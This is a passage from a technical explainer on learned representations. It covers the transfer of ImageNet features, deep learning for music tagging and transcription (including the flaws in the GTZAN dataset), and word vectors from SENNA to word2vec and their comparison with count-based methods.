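| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Retrieval, Paris buildings | 78.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
| Retrieval, Oxford buildings | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Retrieval, sculptures | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

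Without extra processing, the features beat the older methods only on objects, the task closest to the one the network had learned. On scenes, birds and flowers they won only with the processing, although the older methods also had help, such as outlines of the flowers or marks on the parts of the birds. On Oxford buildings and sculptures, the features lost even with the processing. Part of the Oxford gap may be due to size, since the winning method there stored at least four times as many numbers per picture. Another plausible reason is that training a network to give all churches the same label does little to preserve the details that distinguish them.

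### How transfer depends on depth and distance

Yosinski and colleagues measured how general a network's features were, one layer at a time. They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the resulting network performed as well as the one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general, at least for B.

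Accuracy could also drop because neighbouring layers learn together, and if one is frozen, retraining may not bring the next back to a good arrangement. To measure this effect, the researchers also copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on B itself, for which the frozen features were certainly suitable.

Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Most of the loss at layers three to five also appeared in the control, so it came from breaking up layers that had learned together. At layers six and seven the control recovered and the transferred network did not, which means those features had become specific to the categories of A. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by about 8 points from a baseline of 62.5%. When the two halves were man-made and natural objects, the loss was 25 points. Even features copied between these dissimilar halves did better than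 random weights, which gave near-chance results when they filled three or more layers.

Networks trained on photographs develop first-layer detectors for edges at particular angles and for patches of colour, even under very different training objectives. This generality depends little on depth. Coates and colleagues got similar edge detectors from autoencoders and from K-means. The detectors seem to reflect what photographs have in common.

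Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers keep learning on B. The network then did better than one trained on B alone, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 when they had copied at least five layers. A network trained only on B for equally long did not improve in the same way, so longer training does not explain the gain. The network with copied layers made about 4% to 6% fewer errors, even though B had hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs of its own.

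### Training from scratch

The benefit of pretraining may disappear on larger tasks. Object detection, in which a system must find and outline every object in a scene, became the standard use of ImageNet pretraining. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained detectors from random weights on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They trained for longer but otherwise kept the baseline detector's settings, which had been optimised for fine-tuning pretrained networks. The results were no worse than with pretraining, even when they used only 10% of the COCO images. Pretraining sped up early learning but did not necessarily make the final detector more accurate.

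This is consistent with the results on birds and flowers, where a few dozen examples per category could not have trained a large network, but it weakens one reading of them. When a task has enough labelled pictures, the same training method can learn suitable features from scratch, which is evidence for a general method more than for reusable features. Reuse also depends on the kind of picture. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) notes that knowledge from ImageNet's colour photographs does not transfer well to depth images or three-dimensional medical scans.

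By 2025 the leading reusable features were learned from collections much larger than ImageNet, often without category labels. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and Meta reported that its frozen features beat specialised systems on several tasks, including object detection. Kaiming He and colleagues had tested only pretraining on ImageNet, so their result does not settle how useful features from collections of this size are.

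## Music tagging and transcription

Computers record music as they do speech, as thousands of measurements of air pressure per second, and for years researchers described music with MFCCs, features that engineers had designed for speech. In *Temporal Pooling and Multiscale Learning for Automatic Annotation and Ranking of Music*, Hamel, Lemieux and colleagues (2011) doubted that these were the best features for music and tried to learn better ones.

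Some researchers applied neural networks to tagging, in which a system attaches labels such as "reggae", "piano" or "sad" to a clip. Others applied them to transcription, in which a system writes out the notes that sound at each moment. Bengio and colleagues write that deep learning reduced transcription errors by 5% to 30% on four datasets and "helped to win" the 2011 tagging contest at MIREX, an annual evaluation of music software.

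### How tagging is scored

A clip can have many correct tags, and most tags apply to few clips. If 2% of clips are reggae, a system that never uses the tag is right 98% of the time, so plain accuracy means little. Researchers instead ask how well the system ranks the clips. Suppose it gives five clips these scores for "reggae":

| Clip | Really reggae? | System's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0.9 |
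| B | no | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two reggae clips with each of the three others gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The system ranks the reggae clip higher in every pair except C and B, so its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Subtracting the AUC from 1 gives the share of pairs in the wrong order, which can serve as an error rate.

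Averaging the AUC over tags measures how well a system finds clips for a given tag, while averaging it over clips measures how well it finds tags for a given clip. Researchers also report precision at 3, the share of a clip's three highest-scoring tags that are correct. A clip with only one correct tag can score at most one third.

### Genre features and the trouble with GTZAN

In 2010 Philippe Hamel and Douglas Eck applied the 2006 pretraining method to music. They trained a deep belief network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, on the strength of each frequency in short frames of sound, then fine-tuned it to recognise genres. The activations of its units, used as features for a support vector machine, did better than MFCCs. The system correctly identified the genre of 84.3% of the clips in GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres. The same features also improved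 tagging.

GTZAN was the most widely used public dataset for genre recognition, but few of its users had examined it. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) identified all but 81 excerpts and found 50 exact repeats, along with 21 more cases in which two excerpts came from the same recording. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley. The Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" is labeled disco, and Queen's "We Will Rock You" is labeled metal. Of 100 published works that used the dataset, Sturm found only five by other researchers with any sign that someone had listened to some of it.

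Repeated excerpts raise scores when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data. Many researchers test a system in ten rounds, holding back a different tenth of the collection each time. When a repeated excerpt is tested this way, its other copy is in the training data about nine times out of ten. Repeated artists are a more widespread problem, because a system can get most of the blues excerpts right by recognising nine performers' voices, instruments or recording quality.

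Sturm tested five systems and found that GTZAN's faults did not help them all equally, so a higher score on the dataset does not show which of two systems is better at recognising genres. Hamel and Eck's 84.3% is therefore weak evidence of how their network compared with older systems. Even the network's advantage over MFCCs is uncertain, because a more detailed description of sound may also be better at matching a repeated singer or recording. Their tagging result is better evidence because it came from other clips.

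### Pooling over several time scales

Hamel and colleagues used MagnaTagATune for their 2011 system. It is a collection of 29-second clips that players of an online game had tagged. They used the version from the 2009 MIREX contest, which had 160 tags, 14,660 training clips and 6,499 test clips. This let them compare their results with the contest's.

Their system first cut the sound into frames of about 46 milliseconds and measured the energy in 128 bands, spaced to approximate how people hear pitch. Neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers used a step called whitening to replace the 128 numbers with 120 uncorrelated combinations, all scaled to vary equally. They computed these combinations from the training clips, without using the tags.

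A tag describes a stretch of music, but a frame lasts a fraction of a second, so the system pooled the frames. For each feature, it kept only a few statistics over a window of time. Combining the mean, variance, maximum and minimum worked best. Accuracy levelled off at windows of about 2.3 seconds. Shorter windows are more sensitive to exact timing, and longer ones discard too much information.

The simpler of Hamel and colleagues' two models fed the pooled numbers to a network with one hidden layer and averaged its predictions over the clip's windows. The other model added a learned layer before the pooling, with the same weights for every frame. The best models had about 350 units in this layer, so four statistics per unit gave the next layer about 1,400 inputs. Backpropagation through the pooling step adjusted the added layer's weights, so the network could learn features on two time scales,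 the frame and the window. Hamel and colleagues used no unsupervised pretraining, though they expected it to help deeper models.

The table compares these models with Marsyas, the contest entry with the highest AUC, which used MFCCs and a few other hand-designed features:

| System | AUC over tags | AUC over clips | Precision at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marsyas, 2009 | 0.831 | 0.933 | 0.440 |
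| Energy bands, one hidden layer | 0.820 | 0.930 | 0.430 |
| Whitened bands, one hidden layer | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.449 |
| Whitened bands, learned layer before pooling | 0.861 | 0.943 | 0.467 |

The best model reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 16.9% to 13.9%, a relative reduction of 18%. Measured by precision at 3, it reduced wrong tags by only about 5%. The network without whitening did slightly worse than Marsyas. Adding whitening, a simple linear step, raised the AUC over tags by 0.025, more than the 0.016 gained from the extra learned layer.

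The choice of input mattered even more. On the validation clips, the one-layer network had an AUC of 0.77 with MFCCs and 0.853 with energy bands. Speech researchers also got better results with band energies, though the gain was smaller.

### What the system won in 2011

The paper that Bengio and colleagues cite for the 2011 victory compares its models with the 2009 contest entries and contains no results from the 2011 contest. MIREX published its 2011 results in separate reports for different collections and types of scoring. One, *Audio Tag Classification* (2011), covers yes-or-no decisions on clips from a tagging game called MajorMiner, and another, *Audio Tag Affinity Estimation* (2011), covers rankings for mood tags. Both list the same 15 entries, including one labelled PH2, evidently Philippe Hamel's. Winning this contest therefore means placing first on a particular collection and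 measure, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify the collection or the measure.

Hamel's MIREX 2011 entry was a weak example of deep learning. An unsigned blog summary, *PH_Pooled Featrues Classification MIREX 2011 Submission*, describes whitened energy bands, pooling and a single hidden layer of 2,000 units. This is the simpler of Hamel's two designs, so any wins came without a learned layer before the pooling.

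*A Deep Bag-of-Features Model for Music Auto-Tagging* (2015) reports better results than Hamel's on every measure, using the same version of MagnaTagATune. Its deeper system learned a large dictionary of sound patterns, pooled them over time and passed the result through three fully connected layers.

### Raw sound against spectrograms

All these taggers still started from a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. With Hamel's settings, this reduces a second of sound from about 22,000 numbers to about 5,500. Engineers chose the frame length, the number of bands and their spacing. Spacing the bands to match human hearing makes the chart a mel-spectrogram.

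In *End-to-end learning for music audio* (2014), Sander Dieleman and Benjamin Schrauwen tested whether a network could learn from raw sound instead of spectrograms. They trained convolutional networks on MagnaTagATune clips. One version received mel-spectrograms, and the other received raw sound and had an extra convolutional layer whose filters slid along the recording. The best AUC was about 0.882 with spectrograms and 0.849 with raw sound, which means the raw-sound network put 28% more pairs of tagged and untagged clips in the wrong order. Although it was trained only to predict tags, its filters became sensitive to particular frequencies, so it had learned part of what the spectrogram supplies.

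The amount of data may explain much of this gap, because a network that starts from raw sound has more to learn. Jordi Pons and colleagues later trained both kinds of network on up to 1.2 million tracks, and the raw-sound version did better with that much data, but few researchers had such large collections. In *Automatic tagging using deep convolutional neural networks* (2016), Choi, Fazekas and Sandler compared several inputs on MagnaTagATune and got their best result from a four-layer network with mel-spectrograms. Deeper networks beat the four-layer one only on the larger Million Song Dataset.

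### Transcription and the model of note sequences

Transcription is difficult because each note produces energy at several frequencies, and the frequencies of simultaneous notes overlap. A system outputs a piano roll, a grid with one row for each of the piano's 88 keys and one column for each moment. Researchers score it by dividing the number of correct notes by the total number of correct, missed and falsely added notes. If four notes sound and the system finds three of them but adds a wrong one, its accuracy is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 60%.

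Nam, Ngiam and colleagues (2011), in *A Classification-Based Polyphonic Piano Transcription Approach Using Learned Feature Representations*, used deep belief networks to learn features for piano transcription. Boulanger-Lewandowski, Bengio and Vincent (2012), in *Modeling Temporal Dependencies in High-Dimensional Sequences*, cite that work as the state of the art and note that it used only simple smoothing over time to correct its output. Human transcribers also rely on what they expect to hear, and the three researchers wanted a model to supply such expectations, as a language model does in speech recognition.

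A language model chooses one word at a time from a list, but a piano's 88 keys allow 2⁸⁸ combinations of notes, about 3 × 10²⁶. Predicting each key separately avoids choosing among these combinations, but it ignores how the notes depend on each other. Suppose the next chord is equally likely to be C–E–G or A–C–E. C and E are then certain, while G and A each have a probability of one half. Choosing each note independently would produce both G and A a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half of the predicted chords would be wrong.

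A restricted Boltzmann machine assigns a probability to the whole combination *v* of notes:

*p*(*v*) = exp(−*F*(*v*)) / *Z*,

*F*(*v*) = −*b*·*v* − (the sum over hidden units *i* of log(1 + exp(*c*ᵢ + *W*ᵢ·*v*))).

The offsets *b* make single notes more or less likely. Each hidden unit responds to a pattern of notes. When that pattern is present, the unit lowers *F*, which raises the probability of the combination. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing *Z* exactly would require summing over an enormous number of combinations, so the researchers estimated it by sampling.

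To make the chord depend on what came before, they added a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers *m* as a memory and updates it at every step:

*m*ₜ = *s*(*Av*ₜ + *Bm*ₜ₋₁ + *d*).

The memory then shifts the offsets for the next step, with *b*ₜ = *b* + *Cm*ₜ₋₁ and *c*ₜ = *c* + *Dm*ₜ₋₁, so the same chord may be likely after one passage and rare after another. Training needs only written music. The researchers used four collections, about 67 hours in all: classical piano pieces, 1,200 folk tunes, orchestral and piano works, and 382 chorales by Bach. They first transposed the pieces into a common key, which made learning easier and built in a little musical knowledge by hand.

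To transcribe a recording, the system goes through it in order and looks for the combination with the highest value of

log *p*(*v* | sound) + *α* log *p*(*v* | earlier notes),

where *α* sets how much the expectations count. With invented numbers, suppose the acoustic model gives 0.40 to a chord with an extra high C and 0.30 to the same chord without it, because the overtones of a low C resemble a high one. If the sequence model gives these chords 0.05 and 0.20, then with *α* = 1 the products are 0.02 and 0.06, and the system drops the false note.

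This model produced the relative error reductions of 5% to 30% that Bengio and colleagues cite. Reductions of that size would raise a system's accuracy from 70% to between 71.5% and 79%. Because the earlier state of the art already used learned features, the gain came more from using musical context than from replacing hand-designed features. In *High-dimensional sequence transduction* (2012), the same three researchers combined the two parts into a single model that maps sound to notes, and roughly halved the error of earlier methods.

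The sequence model also worked on data other than music. On simulated videos of bouncing balls, it had less than half the prediction error of an earlier network of the same family (0.96 against 2.11), and on recordings of human movement its error was about 19% lower. The researchers trained it separately on each kind of data, so these results are evidence that the method is general, but not that the features it learns can be reused.

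### One pretrained model for many musical tasks

Image researchers could reuse ImageNet features by 2014, but music had no equally standard network. In *One Deep Music Representation to Rule Them All?*, Kim, Urbano and colleagues (2018) suggest that this is because people describe music in many parallel ways, some of them subjective. For example, a network trained only to predict the year of release may ignore tempo, and would then be of little help for tasks that depend on tempo.

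Researchers tested whether training networks on several kinds of label would produce better representations of music. They used 30-second previews of songs from the Million Song Dataset. Some networks were trained to predict whether two snippets came from the same track, and others to predict tempo, year of release or listeners' tags. Some were trained on several of these tasks at once, with different numbers of shared layers. The researchers then tested the representations on other datasets, including ones for genre recognition and music recommendation. Representations learned from more kinds of label generally worked better. The test sets included GTZAN, whose faults Sturm had catalogued five years earlier.

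Pretrained taggers also became available, such as the networks in *musicnn* (2019). The best of these has an AUC of 0.907 on MagnaTagATune, which is not comparable with Hamel's 0.861 because musicnn's version of the collection has 50 tags instead of 160. A high AUC also does not guarantee good search results. For a tag that applies to 100 of 10,000 clips, an AUC of 0.907 means that, on average, about 920 wrong clips rank above each right one.

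By 2025 the leading music models learned mostly from unlabelled recordings, by predicting parts of the sound hidden during training. *OMAR-RQ* (2025) trained such a model on more than 300,000 hours of music. With its weights frozen, the model did better than other open models of its kind on tasks including tagging, chord recognition and beat tracking. *CMI-Bench* (2025) found that general-purpose models that take in sound and answer in words performed well below systems trained for individual music tasks.

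## Word vectors and the labelling of words in sentences

Speech, music and pictures reach a computer as measurements, and nearby values mean similar things. This isn't true of a word's index in a dictionary. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, numbered words by how common they were, so "France" was word 454, and word 455 could be completely unrelated. A network that reads text must therefore first learn a more useful list of numbers for each word.

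### Turning words into vectors

Older language systems usually represented each word as a list of numbers as long as the dictionary, with a one at the word's own position and zeros everywhere else. Any two of these lists differ in exactly two places, so "France" is as far from "Belgium" as from "yellowish", and a linear predictor learns a separate weight for every word. Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010), in *Word representations*, point out that such a system estimates weights poorly for words that are rare in the labelled data and cannot handle words that never occur there. Most words are rare; for example, in the newspaper text that Collobert and colleagues used, the most common 15% of words make up about 90% of the text.

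A network can replace these long lists with a table that has one short column of numbers, the word vector, for each word. Looking up a column gives the same result as multiplying the table by the word's list of zeros and a one, so the table is an ordinary layer of weights that backpropagation can adjust. Collobert and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers for 100,000 words, or 5 million weights, while the rest of their network for tagging parts of speech has fewer than 100,000 weights. Each training example adjusts only the vectors of the few words it contains, so a rare word's vector stays close to its random starting value unless the network is trained on a great deal of text.

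### The four tasks

Collobert and Weston worked at NEC Laboratories in Princeton. With four co-authors they extended their 2008 system into SENNA, a free program that they described in 2011. They tested their networks on four standard tasks. As baselines they chose well-established systems that had used little or no extra labelled data:

| Task | What the system marks | Labelled training words | Baseline score |
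| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Each word's grammatical class, such as plural noun or adverb | 912,344 | 97.24 |
| Chunking | Short phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases | 211,727 | 94.29 |
| Name recognition | Names of people, places and organisations | 203,621 | 89.31 |
| Semantic role labelling | Who did what to whom | 950,028 | 77.92 |

The score for part-of-speech tagging is the percentage of words with the right tag. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of the marked phrases that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the true phrases that the system finds:

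F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a text contains 100 names. A system marks 90 phrases as names, and 80 of them are correct. Its precision is 80/90, its recall is 80/100, and its F1 is 84.2%. A phrase counts as correct only if the system gets both its boundaries and its type right.

A system can mark the phrases in a sentence by labelling each word. In "The luxury auto maker sold 1,214 cars", the first four words get the labels "begins a noun phrase", "inside", "inside" and "ends". One-word phrases have a separate label, and words outside any phrase have another. With phrases marked this way, the same kind of network can do all four tasks.

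### From a window of words to a sequence of labels

Collobert and colleagues' network labels a word using a five-word window centred on it. It looks up 50 numbers for each word in the window and 5 more that record capitalisation, since the dictionary is all in lower case. These 275 numbers feed one hidden layer of 300 units, and the output is a score for each possible label. Speech recognition networks worked in much the same way, scoring the middle frame of a window.

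Five words are often too few for labelling semantic roles, because the verb can be far from the word being labelled. For this task the network takes the whole sentence as input. It extends each word's vector with numbers that encode the word's distance from the verb and from the word to be labelled. It then computes 300 features at every position and keeps only the highest value of each feature across the sentence. The result has the same length for every sentence, so ordinary layers can process it. In one example, most of the values kept came from positions around the verb and the word to be labelled.

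Neighbouring labels also constrain each other. The label "inside a noun phrase" cannot follow "outside any phrase", for instance. Collobert and colleagues therefore scored whole sequences of labels:

score = the sum, over all words *t*, of *A*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + *f*(*y*ₜ, *t*),

where *y*ₜ is the label of word *t*, *f* is the network's score for that label, and *A* is a learned table of scores for moving from one label to the next, similar to the transition probabilities in a speech recogniser. Training raises the score of the correct sequence relative to all others. This raised the F1 for semantic roles from 55.40 to 70.99, but it raised part-of-speech accuracy only from 96.31% to 96.37%, since a word's part of speech depends less on the label before it.

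### Ranking real text above corrupted text

To get better vectors than the labelled data could provide, Collobert and Weston trained a network on unlabelled text. They took a window of real text, *x*, and made a corrupted copy, *x*′, by replacing the middle word with a random one from the dictionary. The network gave each window a single score *f*, and training reduced

max(0, 1 − *f*(*x*) + *f*(*x*′)).

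For example, if the model gives the window "cat sat on the mat" a score of 1.2 and the corrupted copy "cat sat purple the mat" a score of 0.7, the loss is 1 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and training raises the real window's score and lowers the copy's. Once the real window scores at least one point higher than the copy, the loss is zero and training on this pair doesn't change the weights.

Earlier neural language models predicted the next word by computing a probability for every word in the dictionary, which was slow. Collobert and colleagues also objected to probabilities because common phrases largely determine how well such a model scores, although a learner can discover just as much about grammar from rare but correct phrases.

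The ranking gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Real text contains both "the president of France arrived" and "the president of Austria arrived", and the network must score both highly. The easiest way to do so is to give the two countries similar vectors, because a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs.

In 2011 Collobert and colleagues trained such a network for about four weeks on 631 million words of Wikipedia, starting with the 5,000 most common words and extending the dictionary in steps to 100,000. They then trained it for three more weeks with another 221 million words of Reuters news added. The nearest neighbours of "France" included Austria, Belgium and Germany, whereas they had included "persuade" and "Blackstock" when the network learned its vectors only from labelled semantic roles. Most of the techniques were at least ten years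 old, but the researchers remarked that if they had begun training ten years earlier, on a computer of that time, it would only have been nearing completion in 2011.

### Scores with and without pretrained vectors

In the 2008 experiments, several tasks shared one table of word vectors. At each step, training picked a task, picked an example of it and adjusted the weights. With vectors of 50 numbers, the share of words with the wrong semantic role was as follows:

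| Tasks trained together | Words labelled wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic roles only | 17.33% |
| With name recognition | 17.29% |
| With part-of-speech tagging | 16.57% |
| With chunking | 16.39% |
| With related words from WordNet | 15.17% |
| With ranking of unlabelled text | 14.30% |
| With ranking, tagging, chunking and names | 14.44% |

Training on unlabelled text helped more than training on any labelled task, and adding the labelled tasks did not help further. The best network made 14% fewer errors than an older system based on parse trees, which had an error rate of 16.54%.

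Collobert and Weston called this result state of the art, but it depended on the measure and the opponent. Their training had aimed at the share of wrong words, while most researchers used F1. In the 2011 comparison on F1, with a stronger baseline and a different test set, the network was behind:

| System | Parts of speech | Chunking | Names | Semantic roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |
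| Network, random starting vectors | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
| Network, pretrained vectors | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
| Pretrained vectors, tasks trained together | 97.22 | 94.10 | 88.62 | 74.29 |
| SENNA, with some hand-designed features | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 75.49 |

Pretraining removed 23% of the errors in part-of-speech tagging, 34% in chunking, 39% in name recognition and 11% in semantic role labelling, if 100 minus the score is taken as the error rate. These gains are large, comparable to those in speech, but they are measured against the same network without pretraining. Compared with the older systems, the pretrained network was roughly level on the first three tasks and behind on semantic role labelling. Training the tasks together added little, except in chunking.

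SENNA beat the baseline on three tasks only after Collobert and colleagues added some of the features they had set out to avoid. They gave the part-of-speech tagger the last two letters of each word, the chunker part-of-speech tags, and the name recogniser a list of 8,000 known names. Even then, the margins were tiny. When they trained ten networks from different random starting weights, the chunking scores ranged from 93.99 to 94.32. SENNA's chunking score equals the best of those ten runs, while their average, 94.17, was slightly below the baseline. For parts of speech and names, even the worst of the ten runs was just above the baseline.

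Some older systems also outperformed the baselines. The best part-of-speech tagger that Collobert and colleagues list reached 97.33%, and the best chunker, which combined the votes of several classifiers, reached 95.23.

In semantic role labelling, SENNA made 11% more errors than the baseline, probably because the baseline used six parse trees for each sentence. With features from a single parse tree, the network scored 76.06. When both systems used the same single tree on the validation data, the network scored 75.42 and the baseline 74.76. Pretraining on windows of text had therefore not supplied all the grammatical information the task required, but the network used that information well when a parse tree provided it.

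SENNA's clearest advantage was speed. It tagged the parts of speech in the test set in 4 seconds, compared with 64 and 833 seconds for two older taggers, and labelled semantic roles in 51 seconds, compared with 6,253 for the baseline. Collobert and colleagues attribute this speed to SENNA's simple input features and to its not depending on other language programs.

### Adding word vectors to existing systems

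Researchers could benefit from word vectors without adopting a neural network. Turian and colleagues added vectors as extra features to good linear systems for chunking and name recognition. They trained the vectors on 37 million words of Reuters news, using their own version of Collobert and Weston's method. For comparison, they also tried features from Brown clusters. A 1992 algorithm produces these clusters by sorting words into a tree of groups according to which words occur next to each other, and a word's features are its groups at several levels of the tree.

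| Features added | Chunking | Names | Names in another news collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.79 | 84.39 | 67.48 |
| Word vectors, 50 numbers | 94.10 | 87.93 | 75.74 |
| Brown clusters | 94.11 | 88.52 | 78.84 |
| Both | 94.35 | 89.31 | 80.13 |

Word vectors removed 23% of the errors in name recognition but only 5% in chunking. This makes sense, because many names in a test never occur in the labelled training data, while chunking depends mostly on common words. The Reuters collection includes the text of the main name-recognition test, so the vectors were trained on the test sentences, though not on their labels. This overlap cannot explain the even larger improvement on the other collection, which was not used to train the vectors.

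Word clusters made with a method from 1992 did as well as neural word vectors at chunking and better at recognising names. Turian and colleagues suggest that the clustering algorithm assigns a rare word firmly to a cluster, while the word's vector hardly moves from its starting point during training. The clusters led to fewer errors on rare words, which supports this explanation. Neural methods therefore shouldn't get all the credit for the gains from unlabelled text. Combining the clusters and vectors worked better than using either alone, so they must have captured partly different information.

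Chunkers and name recognisers that used unlabelled text directly in training still did better in some cases, and one reached 95.15 on chunking with a billion words of it. But researchers had to adopt a particular model to use these methods, whereas anyone could download a file of word vectors and add it to an existing program. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Turian and colleagues its ten-year Test of Time award.

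### Whether hidden layers helped

SENNA differed from most older taggers in two ways at once, with word vectors in place of hand-designed features and a non-linear hidden layer in place of a weighted sum. In 2013 Wang and Manning, in *Effect of Non-linear Deep Architecture in Sequence Labeling*, separated the two. They compared SENNA's kind of network with a conditional random field, the standard linear method. It scores sequences of labels in the same way, with a table of transitions, but the score of each label is a plain weighted sum of the features. The F1 scores for name recognition were:

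| Input | Linear | With a hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-designed features | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| Word vectors | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Both | 87.7 | 87.1 |

The hidden layer removed about a fifth of the errors when the system used only word vectors, but slightly increased them when it used hand-designed features. The best system overall was linear. The systems ranked in the same order on two other collections of news.

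One reason is that the 437,905 hand-designed features already included many combinations, such as particular pairs of neighbouring words, which a hidden layer would otherwise have to discover. Wang and Manning also point to the difficulty of training. A hidden layer of 300 units on so many features has over 100 million weights, but the labelled data contain only about 200,000 words. They tested this explanation by adding a hidden layer without the non-linear function, which can represent only what a plain linear model can. Its score also fell, to 83.9, so much of the drop must have come from training. When they kept less than about 30% of the features, the non-linear network scored slightly higher than the linear model.

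Collobert and colleagues had run a similar comparison in 2011. With their word vectors held fixed and a few other features added, the non-linear network scored 88.79 on labelling names and the linear version scored 86.64. The gap was much wider for semantic roles, 72.24 against 59.11. But the linear version used only a window of words, while the non-linear network used the whole sentence, so the experiment does not show how much of that gap was due to non-linearity.

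The evidence for depth is thus weaker here than in speech recognition, where seven layers did much better than one layer with about the same number of weights. SENNA's networks for parts of speech, chunking and names had only one hidden layer. Non-linear layers may have become more useful with better vectors. *Locally-Contextual Nonlinear CRFs for Sequence Labeling* (Shah, Xiao and Barber, 2021) used vectors that depend on the sentence around a word, and its non-linear model consistently beat the linear method. The model also took the neighbouring words' vectors as direct input, which may account for part of the gain.

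### word2vec and the counting of words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google removed the hidden layer from the network used to train word vectors. Their program, word2vec, was easy to adopt, and its simple design let them train on several orders of magnitude more text than earlier published models. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes its best-known method, skip-gram with negative sampling.

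Skip-gram learns vectors that predict which words occur near each other. For "the cat sat on the mat" and a window of two words on each side, the word "sat" gives four pairs: "sat" with "the", "cat", "on" and "the" again. The method has two vectors for every dictionary entry, a word vector *w* for when it is the middle word and a context vector *c* for when it is a neighbour. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products gives the dot product *w*·*c*. The method estimates the probability that a pair comes from real text as

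σ(*w*·*c*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*c*)).

For every real pair, training also draws *k* random context words *n*₁ to *n*ₖ and raises

log σ(*w*·*c*) + log σ(−*w*·*n*₁) + … + log σ(−*w*·*n*ₖ).

The first term grows as the real pair's dot product rises, and the other terms grow as the random pairs' dot products fall. As in Collobert and Weston's method, the model is trained to distinguish real text from corrupted text, but it computes only a few dot products.

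Mikolov and colleagues drew the random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another came up only 1,000 times as often. They also skipped many occurrences of very common words, which made training faster and improved the vectors of less common ones. With the trained vectors, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gave a result close to "Paris".

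This looked like something that only a neural method could discover. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram approximates a table linguists already knew how to compute by counting. Let #(*w*, *c*) be the number of times a word and a context occur together, #(*w*) and #(*c*) the number of pairs that contain each, and *D* the total number of pairs. For simplicity, suppose that training draws random contexts in proportion to their plain frequency. The word then meets that context in a random pair about *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / *D* times. Everything in the training objective that concerns this word and this context adds up to

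#(*w*, *c*) × log σ(*x*) + *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*) / *D* × log σ(−*x*),

where *x* = *w*·*c*. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the best value:

*x* = log[#(*w*, *c*) × *D* / (#(*w*) × #(*c*))] − log *k*.

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. The target for each dot product is therefore one entry in a table of PMI values, minus log *k*.

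In an invented example, the word "Canada" occurs in 1,000 of 1,000,000 pairs and the context "snow" in 2,000, so chance alone would put them together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log (40 / 2) = log 20, or about 3.00 with natural logarithms. With *k* = 5, the target for the dot product is log 20 − log 5, or about 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39, and the estimated probability that the pair is real is σ(1.39) = 0.8. Counting gives the same answer, because training uses 40 real pairs of "Canada" and "snow" and about 5 × 2 = 10 random ones, and 40 / 50 = 0.8.

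The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell independently. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia, the table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, about 36 billion cells, and the vectors had at most 1,000 numbers. With vectors this short, skip-gram can only approximate the table, and it fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Pairs that never occur are another difficulty, because their PMI is the logarithm of zero. Researchers who work with counts usually replace all negative values with zero.

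Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram with singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a table into short vectors. This method penalises errors equally in every cell. Its vectors did at least as well as skip-gram's on tests of similarity in meaning. Skip-gram remained better on analogies such as the one with Madrid and Paris, and Levy and Goldberg conjecture that this is because it fits frequent pairs more closely.

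### Do learned vectors beat counts?

Marco Baroni, Georgiana Dinu and Germán Kruszewski had tested this more broadly in *Don't count, predict!* (2014). They compared vectors built from counts with vectors trained to predict words, using dozens of settings for each, on tasks that included judging how related two words are, picking synonyms, sorting nouns into categories and solving analogies. The predictive vectors performed clearly better on almost every task, which surprised the researchers.

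Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan disagreed a year later in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). They argued that several of word2vec's design choices had nothing to do with prediction. For example, it gave nearby words more weight than distant ones, and it used the 3/4 power, which has a direct equivalent in the formula for PMI. When they gave the counting methods the same options and tuned all methods alike, most differences became small, and no method was consistently best.

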